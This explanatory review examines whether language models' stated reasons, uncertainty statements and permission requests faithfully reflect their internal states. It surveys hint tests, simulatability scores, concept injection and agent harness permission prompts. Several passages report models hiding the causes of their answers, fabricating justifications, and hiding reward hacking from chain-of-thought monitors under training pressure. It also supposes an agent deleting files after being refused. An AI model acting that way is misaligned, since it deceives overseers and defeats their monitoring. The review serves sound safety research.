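# Whether language models' stated reasons and confirmation requests reflect their internal states

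## What would make a stated reason or a request for permission faithful?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Companies now build these models into software that can also act, for example by opening files or sending email. As they work, these systems give reasons for what they have done, state how sure they are in numbers or words, and sometimes ask a person before continuing. People rely on these statements when they decide whether to allow an action. Whether they should is partly a factual question of whether the words depend on what happens inside the model or are only phrases it has picked up that fit the occasion.

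Suppose a person tells such a system to tidy a folder. It sorts some photographs, then stops when it reaches some old log files, which are records of program activity that are usually worthless after a week. It writes, "Shall I delete the old log files? I am not sure you still need them."

The natural reading, as with a colleague, is that the system is uncertain what the person wants, stopped for that reason, and reports the uncertainty in its second sentence. That may be right. But training may have made "Shall I...?" the usual thing to write before a deletion, whatever the model computes about this person's wishes. Or an instruction that the person never sees may require a question before anything is deleted. These causes can also combine, and probably often do. For example, an instruction might prompt the question, a habit of polite hedging might supply the sentence after it, and some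 real uncertainty might determine that the question is about the logs and not the photographs.

### How a model comes to write the sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation, so producing "I am not sure" takes several rounds. Each round passes through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage of training in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. Many people in that text express uncertainty, and some ask permission before throwing things away, so the model encounters these phrases before anyone trains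 it to be an assistant.

The assistant's manner comes mostly from a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise those that do not, which makes the rewarded kind more probable. Raters see only the text, so a rater who likes a courteous check before a deletion will favour it whether or not anything in the model's computation was uncertain. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the possibility that this training's objectives work against truthful self-explanation.

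Developers also write the norm down. OpenAI (2025) discusses a case almost identical to the folder example in the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In that case, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the assistant to reason about which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. So when a model from a developer with such a policy asks about log files, the question alone is weak evidence that the model is uncertain, because the developer wanted it to ask.

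A model's uncertainty, if it has any, would be an internal state, meaning information in its activations or in its probabilities over possible outputs that affects what it does. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes between receiving text and producing a token. The term "internal state" does not imply that the model has feelings. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) prefer "internal states" to "mental states" because they want to avoid a definition that implies consciousness.

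A rough measure of an agent's internal uncertainty is how much its choices vary across repeated runs. Imagine that an agent is run a hundred times from the moment it reaches the logs, with no option of asking. If it deletes them in fifty-five runs and keeps them in forty-five, its choices vary widely, whereas a split of ninety-nine to one shows almost no variation. The measure is imperfect because a model could contain the information that the person's wishes are doubtful and still delete the logs every time.

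### The question in the text and the box on the screen

The system in the folder is an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a file system, a browser or email. A second program, the agent software, surrounds the model. Researchers often call it a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists many tasks for the harness, including deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it must stop. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its programming agent, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

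The division matters because much of what looks like the model's character can come from the software. An update to the harness can fundamentally change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). Claude Code sends instructions ahead of the conversation with every request, and during a session it adds messages the user did not send. Some of these contain the text of an instruction file that the user or a colleague may have written months ago. If that file includes the line "always ask before deleting", the model receives it, and the person reading the question about log files may have forgotten it.

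A permission request can also come from the software rather than the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) includes when a risky action needs human approval among the decisions the harness makes. In Claude Code's manual mode, when the model calls a tool, for instance to run a command that deletes files, the software checks the call against its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first match. If the call needs approval, the software displays a box with the question "Do you want to proceed?" Anthropic states that the software, not the model, enforces these rules. Written instructions affect what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code permits.

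A box of this kind is a permission prompt, and it would appear before the log files were deleted whether the model's choices were split 55 to 45 or 99 to 1. The person can therefore learn from it that the model tried to delete something, but not how uncertain the model was. If anything, the prompt is slight evidence that the model was confident, because the model had already called the tool (unless it had been instructed that the software would handle approval). In another of Claude Code's modes, a separate classifier model reviews most actions instead of the person, and a block is evidence about that classifier rather than about the model that attempted the action.

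Unlike a permission prompt, a confirmation request is a question the model itself writes. It may seek approval for an action that is already clear (a permission question, like the one about the logs) or a missing fact (an information question, like "Which of these two folders do you mean?"). Only a confirmation request can be evidence about the model's own state, but on the screen it can look much like a permission prompt. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, both reach the developer's application through the same function, so the application has to check the tool's name to find out whether a rule has stopped an action or Claude has written a question.

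With the same kit, an agent's silence is hard to interpret because the agent may lack the tool for asking clarifying questions. A developer who gives the agent a restricted list of tools may leave that one out, and the helper agents that a main agent starts never have it. An agent that deletes the logs without asking may have had no uncertainty, or it may have been uncertain and had no way to say so.

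### Convincing, true, and true by luck

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

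An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A request for permission can be useful in the same way. An agent that asks before every deletion will save some valuable files, but users can't tell from its requests which files it was uncertain about.

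Some unfaithful accounts are easy to catch. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini model to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They attributed this to mimicry of human self-reports in the training text. Those reports are not always reliable either, since people also sincerely give reasons for choices that had other causes. A statement like "I am not sure you still need them" is harder to catch if it is unfaithful, because it is plausible and may well be true.

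Faithfulness requires more than truth. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a model's description of its internal state to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that the description would have changed if the state had been different. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" simply because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting itself at all.

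Suppose an agent tidies a hundred folders and is uncertain about the logs in thirty of them. If it writes "I am not sure" every time, the sentence is true thirty times, but only by luck. An agent that writes it in exactly the thirty uncertain cases looks far better, but that may still not be enough. Perhaps those thirty folders all have "backup" in their names, and the name separately makes the agent uncertain and triggers the sentence. If the uncertainty were removed and the name kept, the sentence would still appear. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) frames the question as whether a model's claims about itself arise because they are true or are correlations that the model learned independently.

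Here, a statement is faithful if it correctly describes the state or process it is about and causally depends on that state or process. Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" for accuracy alone and call the causal dependence "grounding."

The sentence about the logs reports a state and, because it comes right after the question, also gives a reason for asking. The report can be faithful even when the stated reason is false. Suppose an instruction forces the question before any deletion, and the model then writes a sentence that does depend on its uncertainty. The sentence faithfully reports the uncertainty, but it is false as a reason because the agent would have asked anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes this causal requirement in its definition. A step of written reasoning is faithful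 only if the model's activations encode the step's content and that encoding contributes causally to the output, which in this case is the agent's stopping to ask.

Researchers differ on how directly a state must cause the words that report it. Many models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer or act. An agent might hedge about log files in its chain of thought and then write "I am not sure" because it read those hedges. Lindsey would not count this as introspection, since the state influences the report through text the model has already written. Comșa and Shanahan accept a self-report that the model infers from its own output, provided a causal process connects the state with the report. This looser standard seems good enough for the person deciding about the logs, as long as the hedges depended on the agent's uncertainty. They may not have, and the person usually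 cannot check. Li and colleagues point out that a provider's summary of the reasoning, or an explanation written for users, can lose or distort what the raw text contained.

### Learned and faithful at once

A model's "I am not sure" can be faithful even though the model learned to write it in training. Everything a model writes depends on training, including its correct answers in arithmetic. Whether the phrase is faithful depends on the condition to which training has tied it. If developers reward the model for asking when its choices spread widely and penalise it for asking when they do not, it may come to ask exactly when it is uncertain, and its requests will then be both learned and faithful. If they instead reward any polite check near the word "delete", the model may acquire a learned pattern in the narrow sense, meaning wording that appears in a certain context whether or not the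 matching state is present.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of the character it wants its models to have, says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and that its visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. It also says that training is difficult and that Claude may not meet these aims. In the folder example, a model could earn most of the reward for well-judged questions by reacting to surface cues, such as file names and the word "old", because these usually go together with uncertainty. A rater who saw only the text could not distinguish this model from one that asks because it is uncertain.

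The same distinction applies to written instructions. A model told to "ask before any deletion" has to ask whether or not it is unsure, so its question doesn't depend on its internal state. If the instruction is "ask if you are unsure", the question can depend on that state, though the model may still ask before every deletion, as if it had been given the first instruction.

### Two tests

If reading the words cannot settle the matter, something has to vary. The first test is: if the internal state changes, do the words change? Keep the folder, the file names and the instructions as they are, and alter only the model's uncertainty about the logs. In symbols, with U for that uncertainty, one compares

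P(asks | U set high, same context) with P(asks | U set low, same context).

If the two probabilities are equal, the question carries no information about U, however apt it sounds. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise requires that changing the property described in a self-report would change the report. The change should also go in the right direction and concern the right subject. Raising the uncertainty about the photographs should produce a question about the photographs. If it produces one about the logs, the question is linked to some general unease and not to what its words describe.

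Setting the model's uncertainty is the hard part of this test. Researchers can alter activations directly, but then they have to show that they altered uncertainty and not something else. Or they can add a line to the conversation, such as "I never look at logs". This is easy to do, but the model may have reacted to the line itself and not to a change in its uncertainty. Every such method is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of faithfulness measures as an open problem. The test also shouldn't be expected to give a plain yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can differ between tasks and kinds of input, and an agent's questions might well track its uncertainty about files but not about email.

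A request for permission, unlike a report, hands a decision to someone else. The second test is therefore whether the agent's conduct changes when the person's answer changes. It compares two runs that are identical up to the question about the logs, with the person answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. After the "no", the agent should leave the files in place and not remove them with some other command.

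An agent can pass either test and fail the other. One that asks purely from habit may obey every answer, which makes it safe to use, but its requests don't show whether it is uncertain. Another may ask because it is uncertain, then delete the logs even after being told not to.

The second test also requires checking whether the model or the software carried out the refusal. When a user of Claude Code selects "No" on a permission prompt in the main conversation without adding a comment, the software ends the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the software passes it to Claude as the reason for the denial, and Claude continues working. The log files' survival after a bare "No" is therefore not evidence about the model, because the software stopped it from continuing. The model's conduct after a "no" counts as evidence only if it could still have deleted the files.

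## Do the reasons a model writes match what caused its answer?

Setting a model's uncertainty is hard, so many experiments on stated reasons change the text it receives instead. The researcher picks something likely to sway the model's answer, adds it to the question, checks that the answer changed, and then reads the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the addition. If it doesn't, the stated reasons are incomplete at best. Researchers disagree about whether they are also unfaithful, and much of the disagreement is over details of the procedure.

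### The hint test

The researcher first asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. The same question then goes to the model again with a cue pointing to another option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model now answers C, the researcher counts the cue as having influenced it. If it stays with B or moves to D, the case drops out. For the cases that remain, a reader (nowadays usually another language model) decides whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. The score is

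faithfulness rate = (answers that moved to the cued option, with the cue mentioned) / (answers that moved to the cued option).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model switches to the cued option on 40 of 100 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the cue in 10 of those 40. The rate is 10/40, or 25%.

The score excludes the other 60 questions, although the cue may have affected some of them by making C more probable when the model would have chosen C anyway. The researcher can't see that effect because the answer stays the same. The score also doesn't penalize a model for mentioning the cue too often. A model that wrote "the professor's view influenced me" after every question would score 100%, even though the sentence would be a learned pattern and would be false wherever the professor's view had made no difference.

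Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Some cues presented the answer as information the model had accessed without authorisation. For these cues, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1, so in most cases a person reading the reasoning would not have learned that the answer came from information the model should not have had.

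Chen and colleagues found that the chains of thought that omitted the cue were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, the opposite of what we would expect if the models left it out for brevity.

### Twelve models and two ways of counting

Both of those models are now old, and two models are weak evidence for any general claim. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained connection strengths anyone can download. The 498 questions came from two standard collections, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Young used six kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong option. Five added text to the question, and the sixth put that option first. The reordering changed few answers, and the main results leave it out. The other five cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the cue in their chain of thought in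 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to model size.

These figures are much higher than the 2025 ones, but they do not show that models have become more faithful. R1 was in both studies, and its acknowledgment rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment all contributed. None of these explanations implies that the 2025 version of R1 was more faithful than Chen and colleagues found.

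Young's data show how much the definition matters, because two automatic methods classified the same answers. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue to reach its answer. The second searched for telltale words, such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Cue | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
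|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models almost always acknowledge the professor's opinion when measured by the word search, but fail to do so nearly half the time when measured by the stricter judge. A chain of thought can contain "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then reach C by an argument that never mentions the professor again. The word search counts that as an acknowledgment, while the judge may not. The judge comes closer to measuring whether the stated reason is the real one. The two methods also rank the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the word search and seventh by the judge.

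Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer to the user separately for words acknowledging the cue. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. It may instead reflect the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer, since a short reply naming a letter has little room to mention the cue. Either way, someone who sees only the final message is much less likely to see the cue acknowledged than someone who can read the reasoning, and a person whose agent has stopped to ask about log files may well see only the message.

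A model can disclose some kinds of hints much more often than others, and an average would not show this difference. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logical puzzles. It explicitly acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the model's working, so the model argues against it in the text, while a helpful hint gives it nothing to discuss. Helpful hints still affected R1, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. A researcher could detect this effect by comparing many chains of thought, but someone reading just one could not.

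### What happens when training acts on the reasoning

Developers who want a model to stop taking shortcuts might penalise reasoning that mentions them. Google estimated the effect of training directly on the chain of thought by analysing an existing training run. The shortcuts in that run were reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing the task as the developers intended.

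*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of a small run that was not part of any production model, the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

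Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them. Then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Openly mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80, so most of the 61% drop would reflect the model using such words less often, not hacks that it had stopped mentioning altogether. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the training was working.

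Models can still hide what caused their answers when training leaves their written reasoning alone. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic, training rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. The researchers had also tried to raise faithfulness by training Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other.

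### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread over many units and layers, so some of it is lost when a chain of thought puts it into sentences. On their view, a chain of thought that omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They tested models on questions that require linking several facts, and found that other measures judged many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test to be faithful, including more than 50% in some models.

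They offer two further arguments. The first is that models often mention the cue when given a larger token budget, at rates as high as 90% in some settings. They take this to suggest that tight token limits explain much of the apparent unfaithfulness. This may be true of their settings, but it fits other results poorly. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chains of thought that left out the cue were the longer ones. Young allowed up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, and the wordiest model used a median of 3,818, so the limit can rarely have been the reason a model didn't mention the professor.

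The second argument is harder to answer. Zaman and Srivastava use causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause reaches its effect, to show that a cue can act through the chain of thought without appearing in it. For instance, the cue might lead the model to write down facts that favour C, which then lead it to answer C. Changing the reasoning in such a case would change the answer, so the reasoning was not merely added after the answer was settled.

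That is a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication, but the stated reason can still be misleading. If a model writes that it chose C because the evidence favours C, but would have read the same evidence as favouring B without the cue, its explanation describes one step correctly but misleads about what the choice depended on. Someone relying on that explanation would expect the model to choose C from the evidence alone. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that missing hint words do not prove unfaithfulness, and do not say that all chains of thought are faithful.

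Chen and colleagues also cautioned that their questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing any reasoning, so the chain of thought may have been a rationalisation after the fact. On tasks that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, it might have to reveal what influenced its answer.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that hope. They count a chain of thought as necessary for an answer if the model gives that answer less than 1% of the time when it must answer immediately. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that met this criterion, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning. Their explanation is that a chain of thought can be necessary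 for one part of a task while something else influences the answer without being written out. For example, a model may need to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single step as it computes the next token. They suspect that an influence will appear in the text once processing it takes enough consecutive steps, but they have not yet tested this.

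Their method also repairs a weakness of the simple hint test, which treats every switch to the cued option as the cue's work. Models vary from run to run, and some would have landed on C by chance. So Bürger and colleagues sample many answers with and without the attribute and compute

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the probability of the target answer with the attribute present and p₀ is the probability without it. To take invented numbers, if the model answers C half the time with the cue and 30% of the time without it, R is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. At least 40% of the C answers given with the cue must then owe something to it. If only 10% of their chains of thought say so, the reasoning falls well short. But nobody can tell from this which particular answers the cue produced. Bürger and colleagues therefore draw conclusions about sets of responses and never about a single one, whereas a person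 deciding whether to trust an agent's explanation usually has just the one in front of them.

### Can an observer predict the next answer?

Another approach is to test whether a model's reasoning helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, rather than checking what the reasoning mentions. Researchers call this simulatability. Suppose an agent explains that it kept a log file because the file was less than a week old. A reader who believes this will expect the agent to delete a similar file that is ten days old. If the agent does delete it, the explanation has given the reader some information about how the agent decides.

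*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) set out an early version of this test. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer other questions. A good explanation should be general, so that it supports inferences about new questions, and precise, so that those inferences are correct. An explanation like "I followed the usual practice" would not be very general, because it gives the person little basis for inferring other answers.

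Mayne and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a single score, which Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) use in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer. It then has to guess the first model's answer to a related question, once without seeing the original chain of thought and once with it. The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is

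NSG = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no),

where a_no is the share of correct guesses without the chain of thought and a_cot is the share with it. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 33%. Dividing by the possible gain matters because a predictor can often guess well from general knowledge, and the explanation should get no credit for that.

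In six of the seven tasks, the model predicts an outcome from a description of a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The related question describes a similar real person. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the three models they started from scored between 29.8% and 38.4%. No explanation could have raised the scores to 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. A perfect predictor that always guessed each model's most common answer would have scored between 64% and 73%. The chains of thought therefore achieved roughly half of the highest possible score, which is a far more favourable result than those from the hint tests.

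Reading the chain of thought helped the predictor when the model's answer stayed the same from one person to the next. When the change of person altered the answer, reading the reasoning made the predictions slightly worse, by two or three percentage points. People who ask an agent for its reasons often want to know what would have changed its decision, for instance whether it would have left the logs alone if they had been newer.

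The good results may not extend to messier tasks either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied the explanations models gave afterwards for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five predictors, from a small model to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did no better with the original models' explanations than with the transcript alone. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but hurt the strong ones. Tidying someone's folder is surely more like these open-ended prompts than like a table of patient records.

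Researchers do not agree on what simulatability measures. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use it to measure faithfulness, reasoning that nobody can observe the underlying computation directly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which tests human users as well as language models, treats it as a measure of usefulness. So does *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), whose subtitle warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanation.

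The second reading seems right, because an explanation can predict a model's answers without describing what caused them. A model might name glucose as its reason for diagnosing diabetes but actually rely on another measurement that usually rises with glucose. Its explanation would predict its answers for most real patients and would still be false. A model might also decide almost at random and describe each decision correctly, yet score badly because its explanations wouldn't help predict its other answers.

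Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason in fewer tokens, and NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. This was mostly because the models' answers became less consistent, not because the text lost information. Before training, one model answered "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training, it answered "yes" for about half of the patients in the prediabetic range. It still presented their glucose as the main risk factor, but this no longer accurately explained its answers, and its score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

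### Testing the tests

Because these measures give such different results, it would be useful to test them on models whose real reasons are known. A researcher could construct a task that a model can solve only by a certain rule, then see which measure correctly identifies the explanations that state the rule. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that each such "ground truth" is specific to the task built to provide it. A measure that works on a constructed puzzle may fail on a medical diagnosis, where nobody knows in advance whether the model's explanation is faithful. The paper also warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on another.

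These tests cover different things. The hint test checks whether the text names a particular influence, and simulatability measures whether the text helps a reader anticipate the model. A third kind of test alters the reasoning itself. As Young describes, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the final answer varied considerably from task to task. If the answer stays the same whatever is changed, the written steps probably did not produce it. A chain of thought can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that a model's reasoning is "faithful" means little unless we know which test it passed.

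### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI, argues that monitorability is enough for most practical purposes, even without establishing faithfulness. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found evidence that this works in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, where one language model read the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini as it worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was weaker than o3-mini.

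This position is reasonable for someone who only wants to stop bad actions, but it does not establish that a model's stated reason is accurate. If an agent writes "I stopped because I was not sure you still need these files", a monitor may reliably use that sentence to flag a risky deletion, whether or not uncertainty was what stopped the agent.

Li and colleagues give two cases in which evidence for one property is not evidence for the other. In the first, three models analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in one model's activations that was associated with the step "this code has a vulnerability" and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something that mattered to the answer. Yet a jury of language models could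 not grade this model's analyses reliably, even with the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. Its accuracy was 0.42, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 0.53. Across the three models, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

The second case used a hint test with an authority's opinion as the cue. A monitor correctly separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones in a small set of examples, but its success may not have been due to the reasoning, since a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. Seven analyses of the model's activations also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remains unverified, though not disproved.

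A monitor's record on today's models also may not predict how well it will work on later ones. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports work at OpenAI on two rough indicators of trouble: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how much it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better base models and some design changes raise the first, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can raise the second. Together, these findings suggest that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve.

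As a possible countermeasure, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that carries more information about its own output. The training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model gets no direct practice at evading one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But reasoning can carry information about the output while naming the wrong cause, so the imagined model that credits glucose would earn the reward too.

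## Can a model report its own internal states, including how sure it is?

People also often confabulate, meaning that they make up explanations for their choices and sincerely believe them. A shopper might pick the jacket nearest the door, for instance, and then explain that it had the best cut. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977) on this point as a warning to researchers who study language models. Reports of states can go wrong in a similar way. People's sense of having memorised something can come from shallow cues such as familiarity, without any access to the memory itself (Koriat, 1997, cited in the same paper).

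When a model says "I am not sure you still need them," it is making a claim about its own internal state. Hint tests are little help in checking that claim, because they plant an influence in the text, and the claim is about something inside the model. Asking the model more about itself doesn't help much either, since it could be imitating the self-reports in its training text. Researchers need cases where they already know the model's state, and one way to get them is to create the state themselves.

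### Planting a concept

Lindsey did this to Anthropic's Claude models with a technique called concept injection. The researcher first finds the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as dust, by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recording its activations just before it answers. The researcher then does the same for many other words and subtracts their average from the activations for dust. The result is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents whatever is particular to dust.

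The researcher then starts a new conversation that has nothing to do with dust. The prompt explains that someone may inject a "thought" into the model's activations, that this happens in only some trials, and that the model should say whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model reads the question and writes its reply, the researcher changes its activations at one layer from h to

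h + αv,

where v is the dust vector and α sets its strength. The text is the same as in a control trial with no injection, so the model can't find the answer by reading.

A reply counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought that wasn't there. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

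Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine production models tested, all of which are now old. The models often missed weak injections, while strong ones made them ramble about the concept or write nonsense. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm, so the state had affected its words without producing a correct report.

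Lindsey tested whether injections simply make the model more inclined to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. A more serious concern is that the prompt had told the model what to look for, which nobody does in ordinary use. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Asking an agent an open question about its state is much closer to this version of the experiment.

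Even when Claude correctly detected and named an injected concept, other details in its reply may have been made up. It sometimes described the injected thought as intense or unnatural, but the experiment can verify only the detection and the concept's name.

### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey requires a self-report to meet four conditions before it counts as introspective awareness. The first two are accuracy and grounding, which together make a report faithful. The third, internality, rules out reports that a model infers from text it has already written, since anyone could draw the same conclusion from that text.

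The fourth condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the stimulation. That report would be accurate and would depend on the state, but the model might not have registered anything about itself before writing the word. Lindsey therefore wants the report to derive from an internal representation of the state, something like "there is a thought about love here". His experiments offer only indirect evidence for this. He asks the model whether it detects an unexpected thought, and answering yes requires more than writing the word that the injection favours.

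A person deciding about log files doesn't need this fourth condition, because it hardly matters to them whether the agent represents its own uncertainty or merely shows it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. He forced the model to reply with an unsuitable word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. But when he retroactively injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up an explanation for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have a similar effect, so the model was apparently using its earlier activations to decide what it had intended.

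### States that don't reach the answer

When a model denies having a state, the denial may be weak evidence of what is in its activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, but only while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They removed the injected vector before asking the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The wording of the opening exchange contained no clue, but traces of the injection remained because a language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed and uses them later.

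Without further explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% when there had been no injection and 0.3% when there had, a difference that an ordinary test would have missed. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one, so the increase did not simply reflect a general tendency to agree.

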